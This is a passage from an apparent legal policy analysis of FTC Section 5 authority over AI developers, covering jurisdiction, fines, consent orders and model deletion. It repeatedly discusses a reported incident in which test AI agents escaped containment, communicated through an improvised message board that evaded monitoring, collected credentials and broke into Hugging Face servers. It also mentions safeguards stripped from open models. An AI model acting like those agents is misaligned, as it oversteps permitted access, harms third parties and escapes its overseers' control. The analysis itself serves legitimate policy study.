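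### Before anything is for sale

Developers train and test models for months before releasing them, and keep some for their own use. Section 5 covers these practices only if they are "in or affecting commerce". Congress added "or affecting" in 1975. Under the earlier wording, the Supreme Court held in 1941 that the FTC could not stop an Illinois candy maker's in-state sales of packets with chance prizes, even if those sales hurt competitors from other states.

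Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce," which probably includes most internal AI work. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own use, because farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it. Similarly, a developer that uses its own model to write software has less need to buy software or hire programmers. *Wickard* concerned Congress's constitutional power rather than Section 5, but courts often interpret "affecting commerce" in a statute as extending to the limits of that power.

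The consumer requirement is harder to meet. A model that only employees use has no buyers, and employees are not normally consumers of their employer's tools. Deception law also offers little help unless the company's public statements about safety cover internal work.

A company's internal conduct can still be unfair if it endangers people outside the company. Wyndham's poor computer security was internal, but the card details at risk belonged to hotel guests. The FTC could make a similar argument about a developer that carelessly trained a model on its customers' private messages.

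The FTC would have trouble acting against a developer that secretly used a powerful model to speed up its own research. Outsiders might object that the model could sabotage the company's safeguards or help a few executives gain dangerous amounts of power. But the FTC would have no unfairness case unless it could show that the secret use was likely to injure consumers.

### Commerce and consumers in the Hugging Face case

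The Hugging Face incident meets the commerce requirement fairly easily, because OpenAI is based in California and its agents broke into the servers of a company based in New York. OpenAI also could not say that the agents acted for themselves. Dickinson Wright explains that a leading summary of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. One large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but an internal test has no customer who could take the blame.

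An injured consumer is harder to identify. It is doubtful that Hugging Face itself counts as one, but some of its users have a better claim. OpenAI reports that an agent collected and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online, and that these gave it the ability to change material in several accounts. Axios reports that agents also got into the account of a user of another, unnamed service. These users resemble the telephone subscribers in *Accusearch*.

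Their injuries may be too small, though. As of July, Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruder had reached customer data or tampered with public models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). As a precaution, the company asked users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The FTC could add up the time many users spent on this, but a court might see it as trivial. Evidence that the agents had read or damaged individuals' private files would make a much stronger case.

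The FTC would also have to say which practice was unfair. The most promising choice is probably OpenAI's decision to keep testing after a warning. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that FTC chair Ferguson suggested the agency's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. That idea does not fit this incident well, because OpenAI says it disclosed its role the day after it linked its agents to the break-in. Reuters also does not report Ferguson saying which consumers a developer must have injured.

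The FTC has nevertheless sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These demands do not settle whether Section 5 covers internal tests, because the FTC may investigate to find out whether it has jurisdiction.

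Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer on break-ins by AI agents. A Senate bill would address them directly. One nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, so its case does not depend on the consumer injury test in § 45(n).

### Free models and modified copies

The FTC does not lose jurisdiction over a company merely because it publishes a model's weights for free and has no contract with the people who download them, beyond a licence that many will never read. Jurisdiction depends on whether the organisation seeks a profit, under Section 44, and whether the practice affects commerce, under Section 5. Neither test requires a sale. Philip Morris gave away the razor blades that led to its 1973 settlement with the FTC. AI companies that give away models may similarly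 hope to sell hosting or attract customers to other products.

A nonprofit that gives a model away has a better argument that it is outside the FTC's reach. In the same 2026 investigation, the American Academy of Pediatrics claimed that its medical guidance was noncommercial because it was free and the group did not pay to advertise it. In a second order with the same title, Ferguson wrote that the FTC could collect documents and judge for itself whether the guidance was commercial. He did not decide whether the Academy's claim would defeat a lawsuit.

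A hobbyist who posts a model online may be more exposed to FTC enforcement than a charity that does the same. The profit test is part of the definition of "corporation", so it doesn't apply to an individual, who is covered as a "person". The FTC would still need to show that the upload affected commerce and was likely to injure consumers.

The lack of a price does rule out the overpayment theory suggested in *D-Link*, because nobody overpays for a free download.

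Free copies of a model also spread beyond the developer's control. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to write malicious software. A stranger retrains his copy to comply and posts the new version, and a thief uses it to empty people's bank accounts. The FTC has jurisdiction over the company, but an order to stop distributing the original would not remove either version from other people's computers. The FTC could also pursue the stranger if it could identify him.

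To hold the company liable, the FTC would have to argue that the thefts were a predictable result of publishing the weights. That would be harder to argue than in the Rytr case, because both the stranger and the thief made independent choices. But people strip safeguards from published models so often that a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

Free models can also help victims of attacks. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. A developer could cite this benefit when the FTC weighs the harm from publishing weights.

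### Governments and developers abroad

Selling to a government does not exempt a company from Section 5, but the FTC must still find injured consumers. If a military system selected the wrong target, the victims would not be consumers in any usual sense. If a company misled the army about a model's accuracy, the government would more naturally sue over the contract. A federal agency that runs a model itself is outside Section 5, since courts normally assume that "person" in a statute does not include the government.

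The FTC can act in some circumstances against foreign developers, such as the Chinese company that makes GLM 5.2. Section 44 defines commerce to include trade with foreign nations. Section 45(a)(4), which Congress added in 2006, covers unfair or deceptive practices in foreign commerce if they cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, or involve material conduct there. A 2020 extension keeps the provision in force until 30 September 2027.

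The second condition also lets the FTC protect people abroad from American developers. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information. If the agents had taken patients' records, the FTC could have relied on OpenAI's conduct in the United States, and the statute allows restitution for foreign victims. The FTC might win a case against a foreign developer with no American office or assets and still have no practical way to enforce the order.

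| Case | Rule | Gap in Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure nonprofit laboratory | Exempt unless it works for its own or its members' profit | Clear |
| Nonprofit that controls a company | Section 5 covers the company; the parent may be exempt | Absent for the company, arguable for the parent |
| Public benefit corporation | A for-profit company despite its public purpose | Absent |
| Internal use with no likely harm to outsiders | Probably affects commerce, but injures no consumer | Clear |
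| Internal test that harms outsiders | Affects commerce; the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers | Arguable |
| Free weights from a company | The law does not require a price | Absent |
| Free weights from a genuine nonprofit | The profit test still applies | Clear |
| Version that someone else modified | The modifier may be liable; the original developer's liability depends on whether the harm was predictable | Arguable |
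| Company selling to a government or military | Section 5 covers the company, but the FTC must show injury to consumers | Arguable |
| Federal agency using its own model | Probably not a "person", partnership or corporation | Clear |
| Developer abroad | Section 5 applies if foreseeable injury or material conduct occurs in the United States | Absent in law, though enforcement may fail |

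## Fines, refunds and deterrence

A first violation of Section 5 normally brings no fine, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. The FTC can sometimes recover money for victims instead, but the Supreme Court made that much harder in 2021.

### Civil penalties

The maximum civil penalty, which the FTC set in January 2025, is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). There was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to another agency's June notice in the Federal Register (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 26 – November 6, 2026)* shows that the FTC was still quoting $53,088 in late October.

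The same maximum applies to breaches of FTC orders and rules, and to conduct the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case. The rules mostly cover specific commercial practices. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) gives examples including the rules on telemarketing, online subscriptions and customer reviews. None of these rules would help the FTC fine a developer for carelessly testing a dangerous agent.

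The FTC uses its litigated cases by sending companies a notice of penalty offences, which describes the condemned practice so that they cannot later claim ignorance. In 2021 it sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies. It could not send a notice about AI agents that escape a test environment, because it has never litigated a case about such an escape.

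How much a company owes depends on what a court counts as one violation. According to Mondaq, continuing disobedience counts as one violation a day, so the penalty for a full year would be at most about $19.4 million. Courts can find far more violations by counting messages or customers. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that each of nearly 18 million promotional letters from Reader's Digest was a separate violation of an FTC order. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

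Suppose OpenAI had already been under an order to keep its test agents isolated when they broke into Hugging Face. The maximum fine would be $371,616 if a court treated the escape as one failure that lasted a week, and about $37 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as a separate violation.

Courts rarely come near the maximum in large cases. When a company breaks a rule, the statute requires the court to consider the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent, and estimated that 35 million consumers were affected. At one violation per consumer, the maximum penalty would have been $1.86 trillion. Amazon settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty, which the agency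 called its largest ever for a rule violation.

### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

For decades, when the FTC asked a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, most courts let it seek refunds for victims at the same time.

The case that ended this practice involved Scott Tucker, whose companies made more than five million payday loans between 2008 and 2012. The loan documents suggested that a borrower would repay $390 on a $300 loan. Unless the borrower opted out, the companies kept renewing the loan and charging fees, which could raise the total to $975. The Ninth Circuit upheld an award of $1.27 billion against Tucker, according to Morrison Foerster (2021).

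The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Court held that Section 13(b) does not authorise "equitable monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement". Restitution gives victims their money back, and disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. Romoser explains in *Unanimous court curtails FTC’s ability to obtain restitution for deceptive practices* that the provision mentions only injunctions. The justices also pointed out that Congress had put conditions on refunds elsewhere in the Act, and that those conditions would make little sense if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

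The law firm Proskauer expected Section 19 of the FTC Act to become the agency's main route to refunds. If a company broke an FTC rule, the agency can ask a court directly for refunds or damages. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that if the company broke only Section 5, the FTC must first obtain a cease-and-desist order through its own tribunal. It must then file a second case and show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

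The FTC normally has three years from the conduct to sue under Section 19. If it starts an administrative case within those three years, it can also sue up to a year after the resulting order becomes final. For the Hugging Face break-in, it would have to sue or start an administrative case by July 2029.

The dishonesty condition is a serious obstacle to recovering money in AI cases. A developer that sincerely but recklessly believed its model was safe may have acted unfairly without being dishonest, so the FTC could win an order against it and still recover nothing for the victims. The FTC also cannot recover money for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, because Section 19 compensates for injury and does not allow punitive damages.

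Section 19 allows a wider range of recipients. A court may compensate "consumers or other persons, partnerships, and corporations", which would include Hugging Face if the FTC met all the other conditions. But a developer could use this wording against the FTC, arguing that Congress names other victims when it wants to include them, and that "consumers" in § 45(n) therefore does not mean everybody.

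The amount of money that *AMG Capital* has cost consumers is hard to measure because annual totals depend on a few large cases. The FTC reported refunds of about $483 million in 2020, $392 million in 2022 and $339 million in 2024, but some of the later refunds came from cases it had won before the ruling. An FTC official told Congress that the agency had obtained over $1.8 billion for consumers in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (March 23 – April 3, 2026)*. Amazon's settlement came in the last week of that year and presumably accounts for $1.5 billion of that. The FTC could get this money because it had also sued Amazon under a law on online subscriptions, which it enforces in the same way as its own rules.

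The agency has looked for other laws that work the same way. In October 2026 it joined 20 states in suing Dollar General for allegedly charging more at the till than the price on the shelf. Crowell & Moring report that the FTC added a claim under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, on the theory that the false prices induced shoppers to hand over their payment details. The FTC might make a similar claim against a company that sold chatbot subscriptions with false promises about safety, but the theory would not cover a stranger who never paid the company.

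The Court said that the FTC must go to Congress to get its old power back, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits FTC Authority to Obtain Disgorgement or Restitution* (2021) notes. In July 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore that power. The Senate did not pass it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The Dollar General complaint suggests that the FTC was still working around the ruling in late 2026.

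### The largest payments and the companies' revenue

Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier order, five times Amazon's penalty. TikTok's case also followed an earlier order. Its predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million in 2019 over its collection of children's data, according to JURIST's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children’s privacy* (2026). The Justice Department sued again in 2024 on the FTC's behalf, and in August 2026 TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, agreed to pay $400 million, about 70 times what Musical.ly had paid. DW (2026) reports that $100 million of that is due only when a court cancels the earlier order.

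State governments reached a much larger settlement the same month, with Meta agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle claims that it had designed Instagram to be addictive and knowingly exposed young users to harm. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with tobacco companies in the 1990s. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

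The best figures for Anthropic come from the filing for its stock market listing, which it made public on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026) gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Based on the filing, revenue for the twelve months to June works out at about $19.7 billion. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so this figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's revenue.

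| Payment | Amount | Payer's annual revenue | Share of payer's revenue | Share of Anthropic's $19.7bn | Share of OpenAI's $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook to the FTC, 2019 | $5bn | $55.8bn (2018) | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon to the FTC and customers, 2025 | $2.5bn | $638bn (2024) | 0.4% | 13% | 5% |
| TikTok and ByteDance, 2026 | $400m | About $155bn (ByteDance, 2024, press reports) | 0.3% | 2% | 0.8% |
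| Meta to the states, 2026 | Up to $17.1bn | $201bn (2025) | 9% | 87% | 34% |

Amazon's payment equalled about a day and a half of its sales. The same sum would have been a substantial cost for Anthropic, but may not be for long because the company is growing so fast. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter.

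Both companies also have enough money to pay a penalty of TikTok's size without much difficulty. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to pay Facebook's penalty 26 times, and has since raised $81 billion by selling shares. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

The FTC's recent cases over claims about AI have involved far smaller sums. Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 over claims about AI advertising, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (August 17-21, 24-28)* (2026). Air AI settled allegations that it had made false earnings claims to small businesses. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to accept $50,000 because Air AI and its owners could not pay the rest.

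### When a fine makes caution worthwhile

A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if the probability of a sanction, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the company would save by leaving the precaution out:

*p × S > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the company has to pay, *S* is the amount it pays, and *C* is the cost saved. Suppose monitoring a company's test agents properly costs $20 million a year, and a company that skips it has a 10% chance of paying a sanction. The sanction must then exceed $200 million to make monitoring worthwhile.

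| Invented case | Sanction | Expected sanction at 10% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation of Section 5 | No fine | $0 | Skip the monitoring |
| Breach of an order, counted daily for a year | $19.4 million | $1.9 million | Skip the monitoring |
| Breach of an order, counted for each of 10,000 people affected | $531 million | $53 million | Pay for the monitoring |

The last case assumes that the court imposes the maximum fine for every person. The penalties against Reader's Digest and Amazon suggest this is unlikely. The fine for a first violation is zero, so the expected fine would still be zero even if the FTC caught every offender.

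A precaution can also cost much more than $20 million if it delays a release. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $109 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, and extra safety tests would delay it by 30 days, the company would lose about $326 million in revenue. With a 10% chance of being caught, the sanction would have to exceed $3.3 billion to deter the company from skipping the tests, which is more than Amazon paid in penalties and refunds together. The cost of the delay could be lower, because some customers would wait, or higher if others went to a competitor.

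The formula does not include harm to other people. A company takes that harm into account only if the sanction rises with it, as refunds and damages do. Even then, a company that pays for only one violation in ten would have to pay ten times the harm from that violation for its expected payment to equal the harm it causes. The FTC cannot make up this difference under Section 19, because the court may award only compensation.

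### Losses larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, so when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, the threat of having to pay for that harm gives it too little reason to be careful (Steven Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

In the invented example of a $10 trillion disaster with a 1 in 50,000 chance each year, a $15 million safeguard would halve the risk and spare society $100 million of expected loss. A developer with assets of $150 billion, close to Anthropic's total in June, can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $3 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $15 million on the safeguard.

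A larger fine would not change this, because the calculation already assumes the company loses everything it owns. Shareholders might also count the company's market value, which is usually much higher than its recorded assets. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At that value, halving the risk would be worth $12.5 million a year to the owners, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

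Smaller companies reach this limit much sooner. Families and several states blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harming children. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). The Tennessee Attorney General (2026) reports that about forty attorneys general have intervened to stop it from using bankruptcy to escape its legal duties. Bankruptcy law generally lets governments continue such cases, but they must then compete with other creditors for the remaining money.

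### What else companies fear

A company that breaks the law risks more than fines. Lawsuits are expensive and take up executives' time, even when the company settles. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI's chief executive attributed its bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Other AI companies have almost certainly noticed.

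A damaged reputation may cost a company more than a fine if its customers leave. The public learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face incident in July, yet the company's revenue for that quarter was nearly 50% higher than in the previous one. It might have grown even faster without the incident, but customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. They had little reason to, since the agents had attacked someone else, so concern for its reputation probably gives a company more reason to protect its own users than to protect third parties.

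Executives can be personally liable too. The FTC named two Amazon executives in the Prime case, and in April 2026 a judge ordered the head of a company that ran a timeshare scam to pay $95 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, according to Mondaq's *FTC Blog Updates (April 20-24, 2026)* (2026). Few people could pay such sums, so personal liability does not solve the problem of limited assets. But it can make executives who decide on precautions more careful, because they could lose their own savings as well as the shareholders' money. An extreme catastrophe could also kill executives and their families, but that risk deters only those who believe the danger is real.

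Restrictions on how a company operates may be a stronger deterrent than any of these. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) argues that the settlement's other terms will change Meta's products more than the payment will. They include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and an overnight lockout, which only a parent can remove. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, in a case where a jury had awarded $375 million in penalties against Meta, accused the company of threatening to leave the state rather than install safeguards. If he was right, Meta was more worried about the safeguards than about the penalties.

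A frontier developer might react similarly. On the invented figures above, a court order that delayed a new model by a month would cost OpenAI about $326 million, and an order to delete a model could cost far more. Even for a first violation, the FTC can ask a court to require a particular safeguard. If the court agreed, the company would have to install the safeguard even if it cost more than it was expected to save.

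## Consent orders and orders to delete models

Consent orders typically last 20 years, so they let the FTC supervise a company long after a case ends. Since 2019 the agency has also used orders to make companies delete algorithms built from data they should not have had. The FTC could use either remedy against an AI developer after a first violation, when it usually cannot impose a fine.

### How an order works

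The appendix to Tjoflat's 2018 opinion reproduces the FTC's order against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory that exposed its patients' records. LabMD fought the order instead of agreeing to it, but many consent orders have similar terms. The order required the company to run a written security programme, make an employee accountable for it, identify risks, adopt safeguards and test them. An independent professional was to assess the programme after 180 days and then every two years until 2036.

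LabMD had to send the first assessment to the FTC but could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. It also had to explain within 60 days how it was complying, give the order to its directors and relevant staff, and notify the FTC 30 days before a sale or bankruptcy filing. If the government sued LabMD for violating the order, the order's 20-year term would normally restart.

Some recent orders give the agency much more information. Under Twitter's 2022 order, FTC staff can demand documents and sworn written answers within 14 days, without a court's approval. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which Twitter's successor asks the FTC to end the order, counts more than 200 demand letters since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It puts the cost of compliance at close to $17 million. An AI developer under similar terms would have to answer questions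 about its internal tests that related to the order, even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Google, Facebook and Twitter

Google's order followed the 2010 launch of Buzz, a social network that made some Gmail users' contacts public. The order, which became final in October 2011, barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme with outside assessments every two years. Google was already breaking the order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies (small files that track people across websites) while using a workaround to place them. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered the tracking, and the Wall Street Journal reported it in February 2012. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million that August.

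Facebook's 2012 order had similar terms. According to the FTC, Facebook broke it within four months by removing a notice from its main privacy page. The notice had told users that apps used by their friends could also collect their information. Facebook promised in April 2014 to end this sharing, but allegedly continued some of it until at least June 2018.

The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and he faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified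 product before launch and report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken the second order too. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from minors' data, and from launching any new or modified product until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. The D.C. Circuit (2024) saw little merit in Meta's claim that the process was unfair, since Meta had agreed to the order. But the lawsuit survived on appeal in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing in November 2026 over whether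 the court or the agency controls the settlement.

The 2011 order against Twitter came after hackers got into its internal systems twice. It barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information and required a security programme with outside assessments every two years. According to the FTC, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses from more than 140 million users between 2014 and 2019 to secure their accounts, without telling them that it also used this information to target advertisements. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019. It paid $150 million in May 2022, or about $1.07 for each user affected.

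X Corp. calls the misuse an engineering mistake and points out that a California appeals court threw out a lawsuit over the same conduct, holding that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed it. The state's supreme court is reviewing that decision, but only on whether the users were entitled to sue. On the other side, the Office of Senator Markey notes that the FTC approved the 2022 order unanimously and that its two Republican commissioners called it an "excellent settlement".

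| Company | Order final | Alleged breach | How it came to light | Penalty | Time from order to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Tracked Safari users, 2011–2012 | A graduate student's research | $22.5 million | 10 months |
| Facebook | August 2012 | Shared data with friends' apps, 2012–2018 | Newspaper reports | $5 billion | Almost 7 years |
| Twitter | March 2011 | Used security details for advertising, 2014–2019 | The company's own disclosure | $150 million | 11 years |

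Without the orders, the FTC could not have fined any of these companies under Section 5 for this conduct. But two of the breaches went on for about five years before the public knew, and outside assessors did not expose any of the three.

The penalties also rested largely on false or misleading statements. Only the Facebook case included a substantial claim about how the company ran its programme, and Facebook settled before a court could rule on it. These cases are encouraging for an order that forbids an AI developer from lying about safety, but much less so for one that requires the developer to run dangerous tests carefully.

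### What the assessors missed

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting firm, assessed Google's privacy programme for the six months to April 2012 and found it effective, although Google had been tracking Safari users for part of that time. PwC also found Facebook's privacy programme effective for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica.

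Two independent studies help explain these results. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that an "assessment" is weaker than an audit because the company under review helps define the standard it must meet. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, examined the reports in a 2018 paper for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. She found that assessors could base their conclusions on what managers told them, and that the published versions contained little evidence that the assessors had tested anything.

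The FTC evidently saw the problem, because Facebook's second order requires the assessor to gather its own facts and run its own tests rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, which also reports to a committee of independent directors.

This seems to have worked better. The new assessor found gaps in Meta's programme that would take "substantial additional work" to fix, according to *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, organised by the privacy campaign group EPIC. Appel (2023) writes that the alleged violations came to light through the assessment. That is true of the gaps, but Facebook itself had announced in 2020 that some apps were still receiving data it had promised to cut off.

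The FTC redacted most of the details, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the gaps were, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023). Meta's 2026 settlement with the states over harm to young users is more open. Meta and a committee of states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026).

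The evidence on X is harder to judge. EY, its first assessor under the 2022 order, resigned in early 2023. Engadget's *Judge rejects X's attempt nullify its FTC privacy settlement* reports that X's lawyers later told a court the FTC had pressed an assessor to find fault with the company's security. In the same dispute, the government argued that Musk had given orders that "may have jeopardized data privacy and security" (Axios' *DOJ* (2023)). In a petition to escape the order, X says EY's replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material breach in the two years to May 2025. X quotes FTI's report selectively, so its account needs some caution, though it may well be accurate.

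An assessor of a frontier developer would need to read the logs and run tests itself, as METR and Redwood did in part after the Hugging Face incident. An assessment every two years could easily miss a problem that began and ended between visits, or cover a model the company had already replaced.

### Why LabMD's order failed

The Eleventh Circuit threw out LabMD's order because it required a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Judge Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD has broken the order by leaving out some measure. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs that measure, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD disagrees. The court cannot tell from the order which expert is right.

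If the judge requires x anyway, he adds a new duty to the order. The FTC may then return to ask for y, and later z, until the court is in effect managing LabMD's business. Tjoflat concluded that a company cannot face heavy penalties under "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The FTC could have avoided the problem with a narrower case. Tjoflat suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

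The reasoning is open to criticism, because judges in negligence cases decide every day whether someone took reasonable care, and they often have to choose between experts. But a company that breaks an order can owe tens of thousands of dollars a day, so there is a good argument for telling it in advance what to do.

*LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, warned that most of the FTC's existing data security orders were worded similarly to LabMD's. The ruling binds only federal courts within the Eleventh Circuit, and LabMD had never agreed to its order. A company that had agreed to the same terms would have weaker grounds to object to them, but it could still deny breaking them, and a judge would have to decide what "reasonable" had required.

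The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, cited the *LabMD* decision and listed the measures that new orders specified, such as encryption, yearly staff training and systems for installing security updates. Security professionals have used these standard measures for decades. There is far less agreement about how to contain an AI agent that is trying to escape.

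### An order for a frontier developer

The following terms are invented, but they show how much an enforceable order would have to settle in advance.

| Subject | Probably too vague | Specific enough to enforce | How it could become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Highly capable models" | Any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power | Developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing |
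| Isolation | "Reasonable steps to contain agents" | Run all hacking tests on computers with no internet connection | Realistic tests of newer agents may need internet access |
| Warnings | "Respond appropriately to alerts" | Suspend a test within an hour if agents communicate through an unauthorised channel | Agents find channels that the monitoring does not cover |
| Safeguards | "Adequate protection against misuse" | Refuse at least 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests | The developer trains the model to refuse that list and little else |

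The rule on warnings could have made a difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's staff would have had to stop the test when they found the agents' improvised message board two weeks before the attack.

A precise rule is also easier to evade or outgrow. Facebook's second order bans the company from using phone numbers it collected for security to target advertising, because Facebook had done that. The ban is clear, but it addresses a practice that was already known. An AI order written after one escape would tend to address the method used in that escape, and the next group of agents might get out another way.

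Agencies can revise an order, but the process can be slow. The FTC may reopen one if the facts or the law have changed or the public interest requires it. The FTC has ruled that this power covers consent orders. Meta has contested the FTC's use of it for more than three years, and AI developers have replaced their leading models several times in that period. If Meta persuades the court that only the court controls the settlement, the FTC may need a judge's permission to update any order obtained through a similar court settlement.

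Kelley Drye's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, a summary of the law firm's comments on X's petition, argues that 20-year orders can lock companies into outdated methods and divert resources from AI. The firm proposes a default limit of ten years, with some duties ending sooner. A shorter order would bind a company to outdated terms for less time, but it would not keep those terms current while the order lasted. It would also end the FTC's supervision sooner, when the company's products might be getting more dangerous.

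Procedural duties go out of date more slowly because a developer can update its plans as its models change. An order could require the developer to write a detailed plan before each test, follow it, record any departure and have a named executive certify the results. A court could then check whether the developer had followed the plan. The weakness is that a developer could follow a bad plan and still comply with the order.

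The launch condition that the FTC proposed for Meta is a stronger version. It largely avoids the problem in *LabMD*, because whether an assessor has signed a document is a simple fact, and it would let that outside assessor stop a release. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* treats it as a remarkable demand. Applied to a frontier developer, the condition would come close to a licensing system run by a private firm, which would have to decide what counts as a material gap. No court has approved the condition in the Meta case.

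Orders can also end early. The FTC set aside Rytr's order after a year, and in June 2026 it asked for public comments on X's petition. X's duties otherwise run until 2042, according to EPIC, which opposes the petition. X argues, among other things, that the order takes engineers away from AI work at the group of companies that includes xAI. A court can sometimes refuse to end an order early. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to approve the TikTok settlement that would have cancelled the company's earlier order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

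### Orders to delete models

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy models or algorithms that it built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in a 2021 article that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them.

Ordering a company to delete its model makes sense because deleting the data alone may leave the company with most of what it gained. A face-recognition company can train a model on a million photographs, delete the photographs and keep selling the model.

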